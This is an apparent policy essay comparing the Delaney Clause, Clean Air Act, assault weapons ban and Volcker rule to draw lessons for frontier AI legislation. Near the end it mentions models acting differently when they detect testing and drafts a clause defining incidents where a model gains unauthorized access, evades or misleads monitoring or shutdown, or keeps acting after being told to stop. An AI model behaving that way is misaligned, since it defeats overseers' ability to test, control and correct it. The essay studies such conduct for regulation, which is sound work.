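Zero had meant "too little to detect", so what counted as zero also changed as chemistry improved. In the 1950s laboratories could typically find a chemical at parts per million, and by the 1980s they could often find it at parts per billion or less. A food that passed in 1958 could fail thirty years later although nothing in it had changed.

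In 1988 the EPA tried to exempt pesticide residues with a trivial cancer risk from the Delaney Clause. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1992, in a case about four pesticides. According to LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*, the court read the clause as an absolute prohibition, even for tiny risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reports that the Supreme Court let the ruling stand, and that EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn. William Reilly, who had run the EPA, warned that farmers could end up replacing low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

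Besides banning some trivial risks, strict enforcement would have removed only about 55% of the dietary cancer risk from pesticide residues, according to a National Academy of Sciences estimate cited in FoodReview. The other 45% came from foods with no processed form, which the clause didn't cover.

The court ruling ended the stalemate. Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*, which is critical of regulation, recounts that the EPA agreed to phase out some fungicides, and that food processors who depended on them asked Congress for relief. Public concern had also grown by then. Mondaq's *Happy 30 Year Anniversary FQPA* describes the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, when a *60 Minutes* broadcast led some school districts to ban apples.

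Both houses of Congress approved the Food Quality Protection Act unanimously, according to PFFC's *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause*, and President Clinton signed it in August 1996. The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives, but pesticide residues in both raw and processed food now have to meet a standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm". According to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, the agency must also count exposure through drinking water and from pesticides that are toxic in the same way.

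The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1996) called the end of the Delaney clause a "symbolic victory for industry", which she thought had defeated zero tolerance long before. This resembles Edelman's idea that a law's title can reassure people while its substance serves other interests. But the new standard covers thousands of food uses that Delaney did not, and processors might not have accepted it without the threat of a ban under a literal reading of the clause. The clause had done little about pesticides for over thirty years before a few years of reading it literally helped produce a better law.

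### The Clean Air Act of 1970

This law had more public pressure behind it than the other three. According to Autocar's *When American cars swapped muscle for MPG*, 20 million Americans protested on the first Earth Day, in April 1970. President Nixon signed the Act that December. Its Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, hoped to run against him in 1972, so both men had reason to look tough on smog.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later. That meant limits of 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide and 0.41 for hydrocarbons. No carmaker could meet these limits in 1970. The *Clean Air Act of 1970* page of the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings, quotes Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, saying that the bill "could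 prevent continued production of automobiles".

The political scientist Charles O. Jones criticized the law for outrunning knowledge, because Congress had answered a public demand with a target that nobody knew how to meet. He was right about the state of the technology, but some of the knowledge was missing because the companies best placed to develop it had little reason to do so. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gas, by the late 1950s. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and the case ended in an antitrust settlement.

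The deadlines slipped after five manufacturers asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 standards. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) shows that an appeals court sent the question back to the agency. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, then set weaker interim standards. Time reports that the chairman of General Motors was still "dismayed" by them, and that Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften both the interim and the final limits. Ruckelshaus thought the public was ambivalent because people wanted both healthy air and fast, convenient cars.

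According to the Congressional Record in 1975, carmakers had won two reprieves, and catalytic converters in that year's models had achieved 83% of the final goal. Two years later, a senator said in the Record that hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were each down 83% since 1970, and nitrogen oxides about 38%. These figures don't quite match, since 83% of the targeted 90% cut would be about 75%. Either way, carmakers had made most of the cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by about the original deadline, but were still short of the full limits in 1977.

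Carlson (2026), a law professor writing in Live Science, says that cars on the road today are 99% cleaner than in 1970. Lead in the air of Los Angeles has also fallen to about a fiftieth of its 1970s level. This is partly because leaded gasoline ruins catalytic converters, so refiners had to sell unleaded fuel.

Congress got the deadlines for its car emissions limits wrong, and in 1977 it relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit to 1.0 gram per mile, but it kept the limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Regulators can measure grams per mile at a tailpipe, and a carmaker can't lower that reading by renaming the car or changing its shape. When companies needed more time, the argument was mostly about dates, and after each delay they still had to meet a limit in grams per mile.

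### The assault weapons ban

Mass shootings led to demand for the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, an evaluation for the Justice Department, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) trace much of the debate to January 1989, when a gunman with a civilian version of the AK-47 killed five children in a schoolyard in Stockton, California. Several states passed bans over the next few years. National concern was strong, but so was the opposition, and the federal law was set to expire after ten years.

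The drafters were very specific. The law banned 18 models and variations by name, along with revolving-cylinder shotguns. It also had a features test for semiautomatic guns, which fire one bullet per squeeze of the trigger. A semiautomatic rifle that accepts a detachable magazine was illegal if it had two or more of five features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a protruding pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
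- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel made to take one
- a grenade launcher

Federal officials eventually identified 118 banned models and variations. The law also prohibited most new magazines holding more than ten rounds.

Nobody can say exactly what Sanders and Casar's proposed superintelligence ban covers. It was clear what the 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered, and manufacturers changed their guns to comply. Intratec removed the threaded barrel and barrel shroud from its TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most often, and sold the result as the AB-10, for "after ban". The gun was otherwise identical and still accepted the old 32-round magazines. Colt removed the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet lug from its AR-15 but kept the pistol grip, because the law allowed one such feature.

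An earlier draft of the law would have covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns as well as exact copies. Legislators dropped those words, along with a requirement to register later sales of older guns, while bargaining with opponents for votes. Popular campaigners had no obvious reason to want the words gone. It is unclear whether the phrase would have worked, because courts would have had to decide how similar a substitute had to be.

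The Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) estimates that manufacturers made more than a million "post-ban" assault weapons in ten years. The center campaigns for gun control, and its figure counts guns that it considers assault weapons but that the law permitted. When the federal assault weapons ban expired in September 2004, the center said that merely renewing it would have done little.

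Koper and his team had already evaluated the ban's first years, and their 2004 update found mixed results. Across six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban. Nearly all of the decline came from assault pistols. Rifles showed no clear decline, partly because legal rifles very like the banned ones replaced them. According to most studies, assault weapons had accounted for only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, so even a large fall in their use could not reduce overall violence much.

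Large magazines mattered more, because criminals used guns with them in 14% to 26% of gun crimes. The magazine limit was also simpler and harder to design around, but the press often overlooked it, much as Edelman would have expected. But the limit exempted magazines made before the ban. There were about 25 million of these, and another 4.7 million were imported by 2000. In the four cities with data, use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s.

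Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence. They expected the effects of renewing it to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". They also warned that it was too early for a final verdict because the exemptions would delay any benefit, and that reducing the use of large magazines might still prevent a meaningful number of injuries. Congress let the law lapse before its longer-term effects could be measured.

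### The Volcker rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted to stop banks from gambling with insured deposits. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed barring banks from owning hedge funds and from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit.

Public anger put the Volcker Rule into law. In *The Volcker Rule*, Krawiec and Liu describe it as a political concession. Senior Obama administration officials had resisted it as unnecessary, but public discontent continued into 2010, liberals complained that the reform bill was too soft on big banks, and the president endorsed the rule that January.

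Banning banks from gambling was difficult because banks do other things that look much like it. A bank that makes markets buys bonds so that it has some to sell when customers want them. Another bank may buy the same bonds because it expects the price to rise. Congress allowed market making and several other activities, including hedging, and left five agencies to distinguish them from the forbidden trading. One sentence of policy became a proposed regulation of 298 pages by one count and 500 by another. Volcker said he would have loved to see a four-page bill.

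Krawiec and Liu counted 18,450 comment letters to the agencies on the proposed Volcker Rule, 98% of them from private individuals. Only 381 were unique; the rest were form letters. Public Citizen says in *Volcker Rule Is a Step Toward a Safer Financial System* (2013) that its members and supporters sent more than 15,000. Meanwhile, the agencies held 947 meetings about the rule, mostly with financial firms, their lawyers and their trade groups. About 11% were with public interest groups.

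### Occupy the SEC

One very different set of comments came from Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that camped in New York's financial district in 2011. The group was named after the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the five agencies. International Business Times' *Occupy the SEC* says it had about a dozen members at its peak, seven of them in its core. Some had worked as traders, quantitative analysts or compliance officers. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reports that they met twice a week for months to go through the proposal line by line.

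The protesters asked for more precision than the regulators had offered. Occupy the SEC (2012) called for bright-line rules in place of tests that depended on a trader's intentions, and for automatic penalties. Its letter answered 244 of the agencies' 395 questions and supplied marked-up text for several sections. It ran to 325 pages, while the longest letter from the main securities industry group was 173.

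The group's letter was detailed enough to address the meaning of the word "loan." The proposed rule excluded loans from the trading ban. The group pointed out that a bank could set up a separate company to hold a pool of assets and lend it money, with repayment depending only on how the assets performed. This would give the bank a stake in the assets that it could call a loan. The letter proposed a new definition of "loan" that excluded positions with the characteristics of a security or derivative, and anything commonly traded for speculation.

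Even *Occupy the SEC*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, called the letter one of the most educated and well-researched of the thousands of submissions.

The final Volcker Rule came out in December 2013, more than two years after the deadline. Its preamble cites Occupy the SEC's letter 284 times, according to *Occupy the SEC shows us all how to occupy* (2013) on mathbabe, a supporter's blog. Citations are a poor measure of influence, because agencies also cite comments they reject. Akshat Tewary, a member of the group, told a reporter that the agencies often agreed with its suggestions and often disagreed, according to the blog Happening Here (2013). The group welcomed a requirement for chief executives to certify compliance, but thought banks could still move their speculation into kinds of funds the rule didn't cover. It graded the rule C- in its *Volcker Rule Report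 Card* (2013).

The letter shows that part of a protest movement can supply technical detail, but not that the movement as a whole can. The group had about a dozen members, many with years of experience in finance, and said that it did not speak for Occupy Wall Street. Technical comment and popular support did help each other a little. The agencies also received a form letter, which the SEC filed as *Letter Type F*, from people who had signed the group's petition for a strong rule, which they could do without knowing how the rule should define a loan.

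### The loosening of the Volcker rule

Regulators loosened the Volcker Rule in stages. In July 2019 they excluded community banks, in line with a law Congress had passed. That autumn they finished a broader revision. The SEC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Simplify Volcker Rule* (2019) describes it as setting lighter requirements for firms with little trading and stricter ones for large traders. The changes narrowed the trading ban itself, according to Mondaq's legal note *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0*. In 2020 the agencies let banks invest in credit funds and venture capital funds, according to National Law Review's *Volcker Rule Regulators Make Changes to Covered Fund Rules*.

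Some of these revisions were reasonable, since small-town banks were never the problem. But banks had a reason to take part in each revision, and most of the people who sent form letters in 2012 probably did not.

It is hard to tell whether the rule made banks safer. Stand-alone proprietary trading was a fairly small part of bank revenue even before the ban, and Krawiec and Liu expected it to take many years before anyone could weigh the rule's costs and benefits. The rule is meant to prevent a rare event, so several years without one are little evidence that it works.

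### What kept the substance in

| Law | Public pressure | What regulators had to measure | What happened to the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Probably modest in 1958, strong by 1989 | Whether a substance causes cancer at any dose | Ignored in part, then enforced literally, then replaced for pesticides | Missed about 45% of the dietary cancer risk from residues |
| Clean Air Act | Very strong | Grams of pollutant per mile | Deadlines slipped; Congress kept the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits but eased the one for nitrogen oxides | Most of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon cut by 1977, 99% cleaner cars today |
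| Assault weapons ban | Strong, with strong opposition | Names and outward features | Makers redesigned their guns; the ban expired in 2004 | Fewer crimes with the banned guns, no clear effect on gun violence |
| Volcker rule | Strong, but mostly through form letters | Why a bank made a trade | Agencies narrowed it in 2019 and 2020 | Hard to measure |

The law with the most public pressure behind it had the best results, which counts against the view that mass politics must produce bad technical rules. The demand for a 90% cut in emissions was crude, and experts had not derived it from any known method. It worked because the rule limited something nearly identical to the harm. Cutting carbon monoxide from the tailpipe reduces the amount in the air, however the carmaker does it. Removing a gun's bayonet mount, by contrast, leaves the gun about as dangerous as before.

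Precise wording was therefore not enough. The assault weapons ban was the most precisely worded of the four and the easiest to avoid, because the people it regulated could change the features that defined a banned weapon. The Volcker rule's definitions depended on intentions, which bank employees can describe in whatever way suits the bank. Nobody could redesign a pesticide to escape the Delaney Clause, but its zero threshold became stricter in practice whenever laboratories bought instruments that could detect smaller traces.

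Having an expert agency helped in some cases. The EPA could delay the car emissions standards without abandoning them, and Congress and the courts kept checking its work. The EPA also tried to make the Delaney Clause workable, but a court stopped it because the statute allowed no exceptions. Five agencies wrote the Volcker rule and later loosened it. Agencies can tighten or loosen a rule, so the result depends on who is still paying attention.

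Attention lasted longest for clean air, perhaps because people could see smog. In the Congressional Record, senators defended the 1970 Clean Air Act in 1973 and again in 1977 against claims that nobody could meet it. Unlike the gun ban, the law also had no expiry date, so carmakers could not wait it out.

### How AI differs

The most obvious difference is that AI changes faster. The Volcker rule took almost three and a half years to go from statute to final regulation. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, frontier training compute would increase more than 200-fold in that time. Carmakers in the 1970s took about five years to make most of the required cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and a 1975 car was still recognizably the same kind of product as a 1970 one. A law that names specific AI models or features would probably go out of date much faster than the list of guns did. AI models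 are also easier to redesign. Intratec had to change its production line to sell the AB-10, whereas an AI company can distill a model to get below a compute threshold without building anything.

The other difference is that regulators have no measure of frontier AI's danger as direct as a tailpipe reading. Training compute is easy to count but, like a gun's features, only loosely related to danger. Capability tests are closer to the harm, but they show only what a model did at the time under the testers' methods, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Car emissions tests had this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory test and run cleaner during it, and regulators didn't catch the company until 2015.

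Measuring whether an AI safety law had worked would be even harder. Koper and his colleagues had years of police records on a crime that kills thousands of Americans annually, but they couldn't tell whether the assault weapons ban had reduced it. As Leicht argues about extinction risk, there would be no such records for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

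## How can advocates keep technical content intact under mass pressure?

Campaigners for frontier AI rules have no equivalent of a tailpipe emissions reading to point to, so they need other ways to keep a technical rule intact through a popular fight. They and their critics have suggested quite a few, but most have been little tested on AI, and none has yet gotten a frontier safety law through Congress.

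### Publishing the law behind the demand

A campaign can keep its slogan short if it also publishes a legal text. Supporters repeat the slogan, and staff give the text to legislators who ask for specifics.

PauseAI, an international protest group, wants a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". PauseAI (2024) defines that phrase numerically and outlines a treaty to enforce the pause, but offers no bill. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wrote a complete bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses a treaty that its governance team published in November 2025.

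| Group | Published text | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An outline of treaty measures | Training a model with more than 10^12 parameters or 10^25 operations, or one likely to exceed GPT-4 |
| ControlAI | A bill for the UK Parliament | A system able to damage national security seriously by defeating or evading human authorities |
| MIRI | A 15-article treaty, first for the United States and China | Training above 10^22 operations (monitored) or 10^24 (prohibited); post-training above 10^23 (prohibited) |

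The best evidence for this method is that legislators do use finished text. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, though these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MIRI wrote its treaty partly because members of both houses of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

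Bills also reuse wording from earlier bills, sometimes in ways that don't fit. The first definition of superintelligence from Sanders and Casar shares two distinctive phrases, "can easily be modified to exhibit" and "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", with S. 2938, a Senate bill from a year earlier. The phrases were probably copied, unless both offices used the same source. But S. 2938 requires a system to show three characteristics at once, including long autonomous operation, and uses the definition only to tell officials in a research program what to study (U.S. Congress). The newer bill uses the shared phrases in a criminal ban.

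Support can also shrink when supporters see the legislative text. Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians back ControlAI's call for binding regulations on the most powerful AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that just over 10 MPs support a specific change to a government cybersecurity bill. Backing an amendment is a bigger step than backing a principle, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

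Publishing a text also gives opponents something to quote. MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took, so nobody could train another GPT-4 or a stronger model. It would move any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, into monitored facilities. As a last resort, it would let countries use cyberattacks or military force against a site developing superintelligence. Many people who would sign a statement saying "don't build superintelligence" might object to that.

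In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt hopes that a clearer proposal would have the opposite effect and attract support by giving people something concrete to rally around. tsvibt also admits to knowing "roughly nothing about policy". Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

### Putting the trigger in the slogan

A slogan should include its conditions, so that supporters who remember nothing else still know when it applies. The best precedent is the 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker recalled that Mary Warnock's committee proposed it long before science made it relevant. The limit is easy for anyone to understand, and laboratories know how old their embryos are. It also helped that no company was yet making money from experiments past 14 days.

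PauseAI's slogan compares models with GPT-4, a product that people had heard of. The comparison was vivid in 2023, but GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier. On the blog Stress Testing Reality, a defender of the proposal defined its capability test as a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The defender conceded that the limits might be too strict or too loose, but argued for erring on the side of caution. Hernández replied that even people who disagreed would respect how concise the limits were. Concise limits still go out of date, as Leicht warned. PauseAI's outline also suggests requiring agency approval for training runs above, for example, 1 billion parameters, a size that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already exceeded in 2019 with 1.5 billion.

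A bill's title can also keep technical content intact by naming the main duty. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their strongest models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Voters who know the title know the main duty, and the title contains no number that could become outdated. By contrast, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would ask a standards agency to develop guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those guidelines may be useful, but they would not stop rogue AI, as the title suggests.

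Even a good name can refer to different mechanisms. ControlAI's "kill switch" amendment would let a British minister order data centers to shut down in an emergency. Such an order could work without the developer's cooperation, but it might also cut off all of the data centers' other customers.

A third approach is to make the demand depend on an official finding. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a treaty under which countries pause when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. "Pause when the official testers say so" fits on a placard and needs no updating. The dispute would then shift to who runs the institutes, and a government that disliked their findings could appoint different testers.

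### Numbers that an agency must update

Legislators can fix the duty in a statute and let specialists change the number. The existing texts mostly allow updates without making them likely.

| Text | Who starts a change to the compute threshold | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, "when necessary" | Parliament or member states can object |
| SB 53 | A state department, which reviews the definitions every year | The legislature must pass a law |
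| S. 2938 | The Secretary of Energy, who "may" propose a new definition | Congress must approve it by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise it | Lowering it would take an act of Congress |
| MIRI treaty | The treaty's technical body | The Executive Council can veto |

Under the EU Act and the MIRI treaty, a new threshold takes effect if legislators do nothing, whereas SB 53 and S. 2938 require them to act. The EU and treaty default suits a busy legislature much better, though the European Commission hasn't used it. Only California requires a yearly review of the threshold. A statute that combined that review with the treaty's default would be stronger than either, and Congress could still overturn a bad threshold, since it can already cancel agency rules by joint resolution.

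To deal with surprises, MIRI's proposal would also let the head of its technical body change key thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Executive Council had to approve the change.

Agencies with this kind of power preserved the Clean Air Act's limits but loosened the Volcker rule. An agency could make loosening easier to see by publishing, with every proposed threshold, the names of the models that the rule would newly cover or exempt. Most voters can't judge a change from 10^26 to 10^27, but they would notice if every model they had heard of became exempt.

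Another commenter on Stress Testing Reality, who works in Tokyo, suggested relying on officials rather than numbers. The commenter said Japan's tax authority draws fairly ambiguous lines, publishes answers to companies' questions, and punishes firms that exploit loopholes in bad faith. The commenter acknowledged that this approach risks corruption and instability. It would also be hard to adopt in the United States, where companies would sue over the first penalty.

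### A populist bill with a testing program

Politicians who appeal to popular anger will sponsor technical legislation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often attacks large technology companies, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on September 29, 2025. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to offer tests for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, including attempts by experts to break the safeguards. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and nobody could release a covered system without taking part. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's $1 million fine is a maximum.

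Under the bill, a developer whose model did terribly on the tests could release it the next day, as long as the developer had cooperated. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days and updated every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing models before setting a passing score makes sense, because nobody yet knows what the score should be. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the program a de facto regulatory scheme that would turn into active regulation, and points out that the bill provides no new money.

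The definitions include popular grievances. An "adverse AI incident" can be a loss of control or an attempt to deceive operators, but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Testers can run an experiment to see whether a model deceives people, but not to find out what it will do to wages. The definition of losing control is also loose, since it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as every chatbot sometimes does. Such definitions do little harm in a research program, where testers only use them to decide what to look for, but in a reporting duty they could overwhelm an office with trivial reports.

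S. 2938 is thus a fair example of a bill that combines anger about jobs and technology companies with a serious testing program, without weakening the program. But it hasn't passed. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026, which might help the bill, though industry opposition might still stop it. The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

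### Endorsements that point to a text

The voters Lupia studied did well when they knew who was behind each measure. For AI bills, a trusted group would have to read each version and announce whether it still does what the campaign asked for.

Specialists already analyze AI policy proposals in detail. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and 16 days later *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), published for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, analyzed it provision by provision. Hardly any voters will read that analysis, so a group with a large membership would need to turn it into a grade, as Occupy the SEC did with its report card.

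Endorsements are a confusing guide to AI rules, however. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and other AI chiefs agreed, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN. The question was reasonable, even if he concluded that the danger is a "hoax". Voters who distrust AI executives may conclude that any rule those executives support must be weak. Endorsements from employees who criticize their own industry are probably a better guide, and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban released statements from several such employees (Los Angeles Times).

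Endorsements also become outdated, because a group usually endorses a bill by name and the name stays the same when the text is amended. An endorsement would be more useful if it carried a date, listed the three or four clauses it depends on, and lapsed if legislators cut one. Public Knowledge did something similar when it opposed the June draft of the FRONTIER Act and backed the July bill after the text changed.

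### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter with a single request, that the US government back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace" advances in automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,293 by that Thursday, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

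In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi credits the letter's wording with making it acceptable to people who disagree about whether to slow down now, whether to pause, and how bad the worst outcomes could be. The letter asks for preparation without taking a position on slowing down now, uses "pace" instead of "pause", and doesn't describe the worst outcomes. By one rough count in the post, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed it, including nearly 10% at Anthropic.

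The press mostly kept the distinction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* states that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and The Next Web's headline refers to "a way to slow AI", which is about right. So press coverage can preserve the meaning of a carefully worded technical request, at least when the request is only one sentence long.

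Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague", and Nate Soares of MIRI objected to it clause by clause. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out of a test, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" would work against a self-improving superintelligence. In thezvi's view, the letter is ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so, because a blunter one would have had fewer signers.

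The request also contains no agency, budget, deadline or list of tools, so a government could claim to have met it by holding a meeting or funding a study. MIRI's plan for adopting its treaty supplies some of what is missing. In its first stage, the United States and China would each track AI hardware and research at home, share limited information, and start researching ways to verify a deal. These are recognizably tools for pacing the frontier, and a legislator could budget for them. They won't be easy to build. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented MIRI's case for a treaty and acknowledged that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

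### Narrow organizations

Leicht prefers a mix of small organizations, each speaking for one group, to a single popular movement. His example is Encode, which paired its identity as a youth group with legislation on child sexual abuse material. He suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Such groups would be harder to capture because each would have one subject, and they would be harder for opponents to dismiss as a front for the AI safety field.

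Encode, a youth group, also worked outside its subject. It officially sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and so helped put a compute threshold into law. This supports Leicht's recommendation, although SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, may be another case. Lau and colleagues report that it has published a roadmap calling for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

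Negotiators can win over a narrow group with concessions, though. The White House has offered child safety groups exemptions and federal laws on their issue, and a group that cares only about children has no reason to refuse or to read the audit clause. Encode has a reason because it cares about both child safety and audits, but opponents can then describe it as an AI safety group with a youth label, the association Leicht wanted to avoid. His approach seems to need organizations whose members care about a single issue, such as child safety, but whose staff also care about technical provisions such as audits.

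### Radicals and moderates

There is some evidence that radicals help moderates in protest movements. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Reading about a faction that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, made participants more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. Reading about a faction with a radical agenda did not.

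For a 2024 study, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab and her colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil protesters disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a mainstream environmental group. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments.

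If the results carry over to AI, a demand for a total ban on superintelligence wouldn't by itself make audits look moderate, but a blockade outside a laboratory might. Both studies measured support for organizations, not whether the moderates got a better-drafted law.

Violence is the obvious limit on protest. Rogers told Transformer that it can bring down a whole movement by making the movement feel "tarnished". OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after an activist reportedly made a threat, and Stop AI and PauseAI both had to issue statements condemning violence. The hunger strikers who protested outside AI laboratories that year carried less of this risk. They also directed their demands at the companies, so they didn't present legislators with a rival clause. Moderates who want to benefit from such protests can publish their funding and commit publicly to a particular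 text, which would at least help voters distinguish them from the protesters.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts over several weekends and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, brief them, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and survey them again. The University of Maryland's surveys include the briefing but not the discussion.

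Organizers have tried both citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in 2024. In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta, with about 1,500 people in four countries, on how chatbots should behave. Neither produced rules for frontier models, and Meta, which makes chatbots, paid for the Stanford poll.

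France's Citizens' Convention on Climate got closer to legislation. In 2020, its 150 members produced 149 proposals with the help of legal drafters. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them, and members complained loudly. An assembly can produce detailed text with a good claim to public consent, but it has no power over that text after it disbands.

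A citizens' assembly on frontier AI would be most useful on questions of judgment that pollsters leave out, such as whether a company should have to report a near miss, or how much of an audit the public should see. Sixty residents would have no particular advantage over engineers in choosing between training-compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

### Staying after the vote

The cuts to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Volcker rule came late, after most supporters had stopped paying attention. A campaign that wants to keep its content therefore needs people to work on the amendments, the agency rules and the first few enforcement cases. Occupy the SEC managed to do this at the rulemaking stage, but most volunteers don't have a background in compliance. Finding money and patience for this work is hard, since few donors are enthusiastic about comment deadlines.

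Starting in January 2027, California will review the SB 53 definitions every year, giving outsiders a regular chance to submit evidence on the threshold. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, anyone can check which companies published their reports on time and how much they redacted.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in Congress may help advocates keep technical content in bills. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen House members and is chaired by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. It plans to help write and advance AI bills, assess the causes of AI failures, and inform the response to them. Moran cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so at least one chair has worked on a bill with a popular name and technical duties. However, only committees can send a bill to the floor, and some of their incoming leaders were reportedly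 lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction. Advocates could use the caucus to get good text written early, but they would still have to defend it in each committee.

### One demand, one clause and three bad amendments

Incident reporting is a good subject for a worked example because the July breach showed people what an incident looks like. The public demand could be one sentence:

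"If an AI company loses control of its AI, it must tell the government within three days, even if nobody got hurt."

A clause to carry it out might read:

Advocates can keep technical content intact by writing it into a draft bill. For example, a bill could require covered developers to report each loss-of-control incident to the responsible Secretary within 72 hours of when any employee or contractor first has reason to believe it occurred. It would define an incident as an event, during testing, internal use or public release, in which a covered model gains access to a computer system, network or account that its operator did not authorize it to use; disables, evades or misleads a system for monitoring it or shutting it down; or continues to act after its operator has ordered it to stop. A covered model would be one trained on more than 10^26 operations, one trained mainly on the outputs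 of such a model, or one that the Secretary designates because of its capabilities. The Secretary would review the 10^26 threshold every year and could raise or lower it by rule. To check compliance, the Secretary could inspect records and systems and interview staff. A developer that failed to report would be liable for a civil penalty of up to 1% of its yearly revenue for each incident. These requirements would take effect 180 days after enactment.

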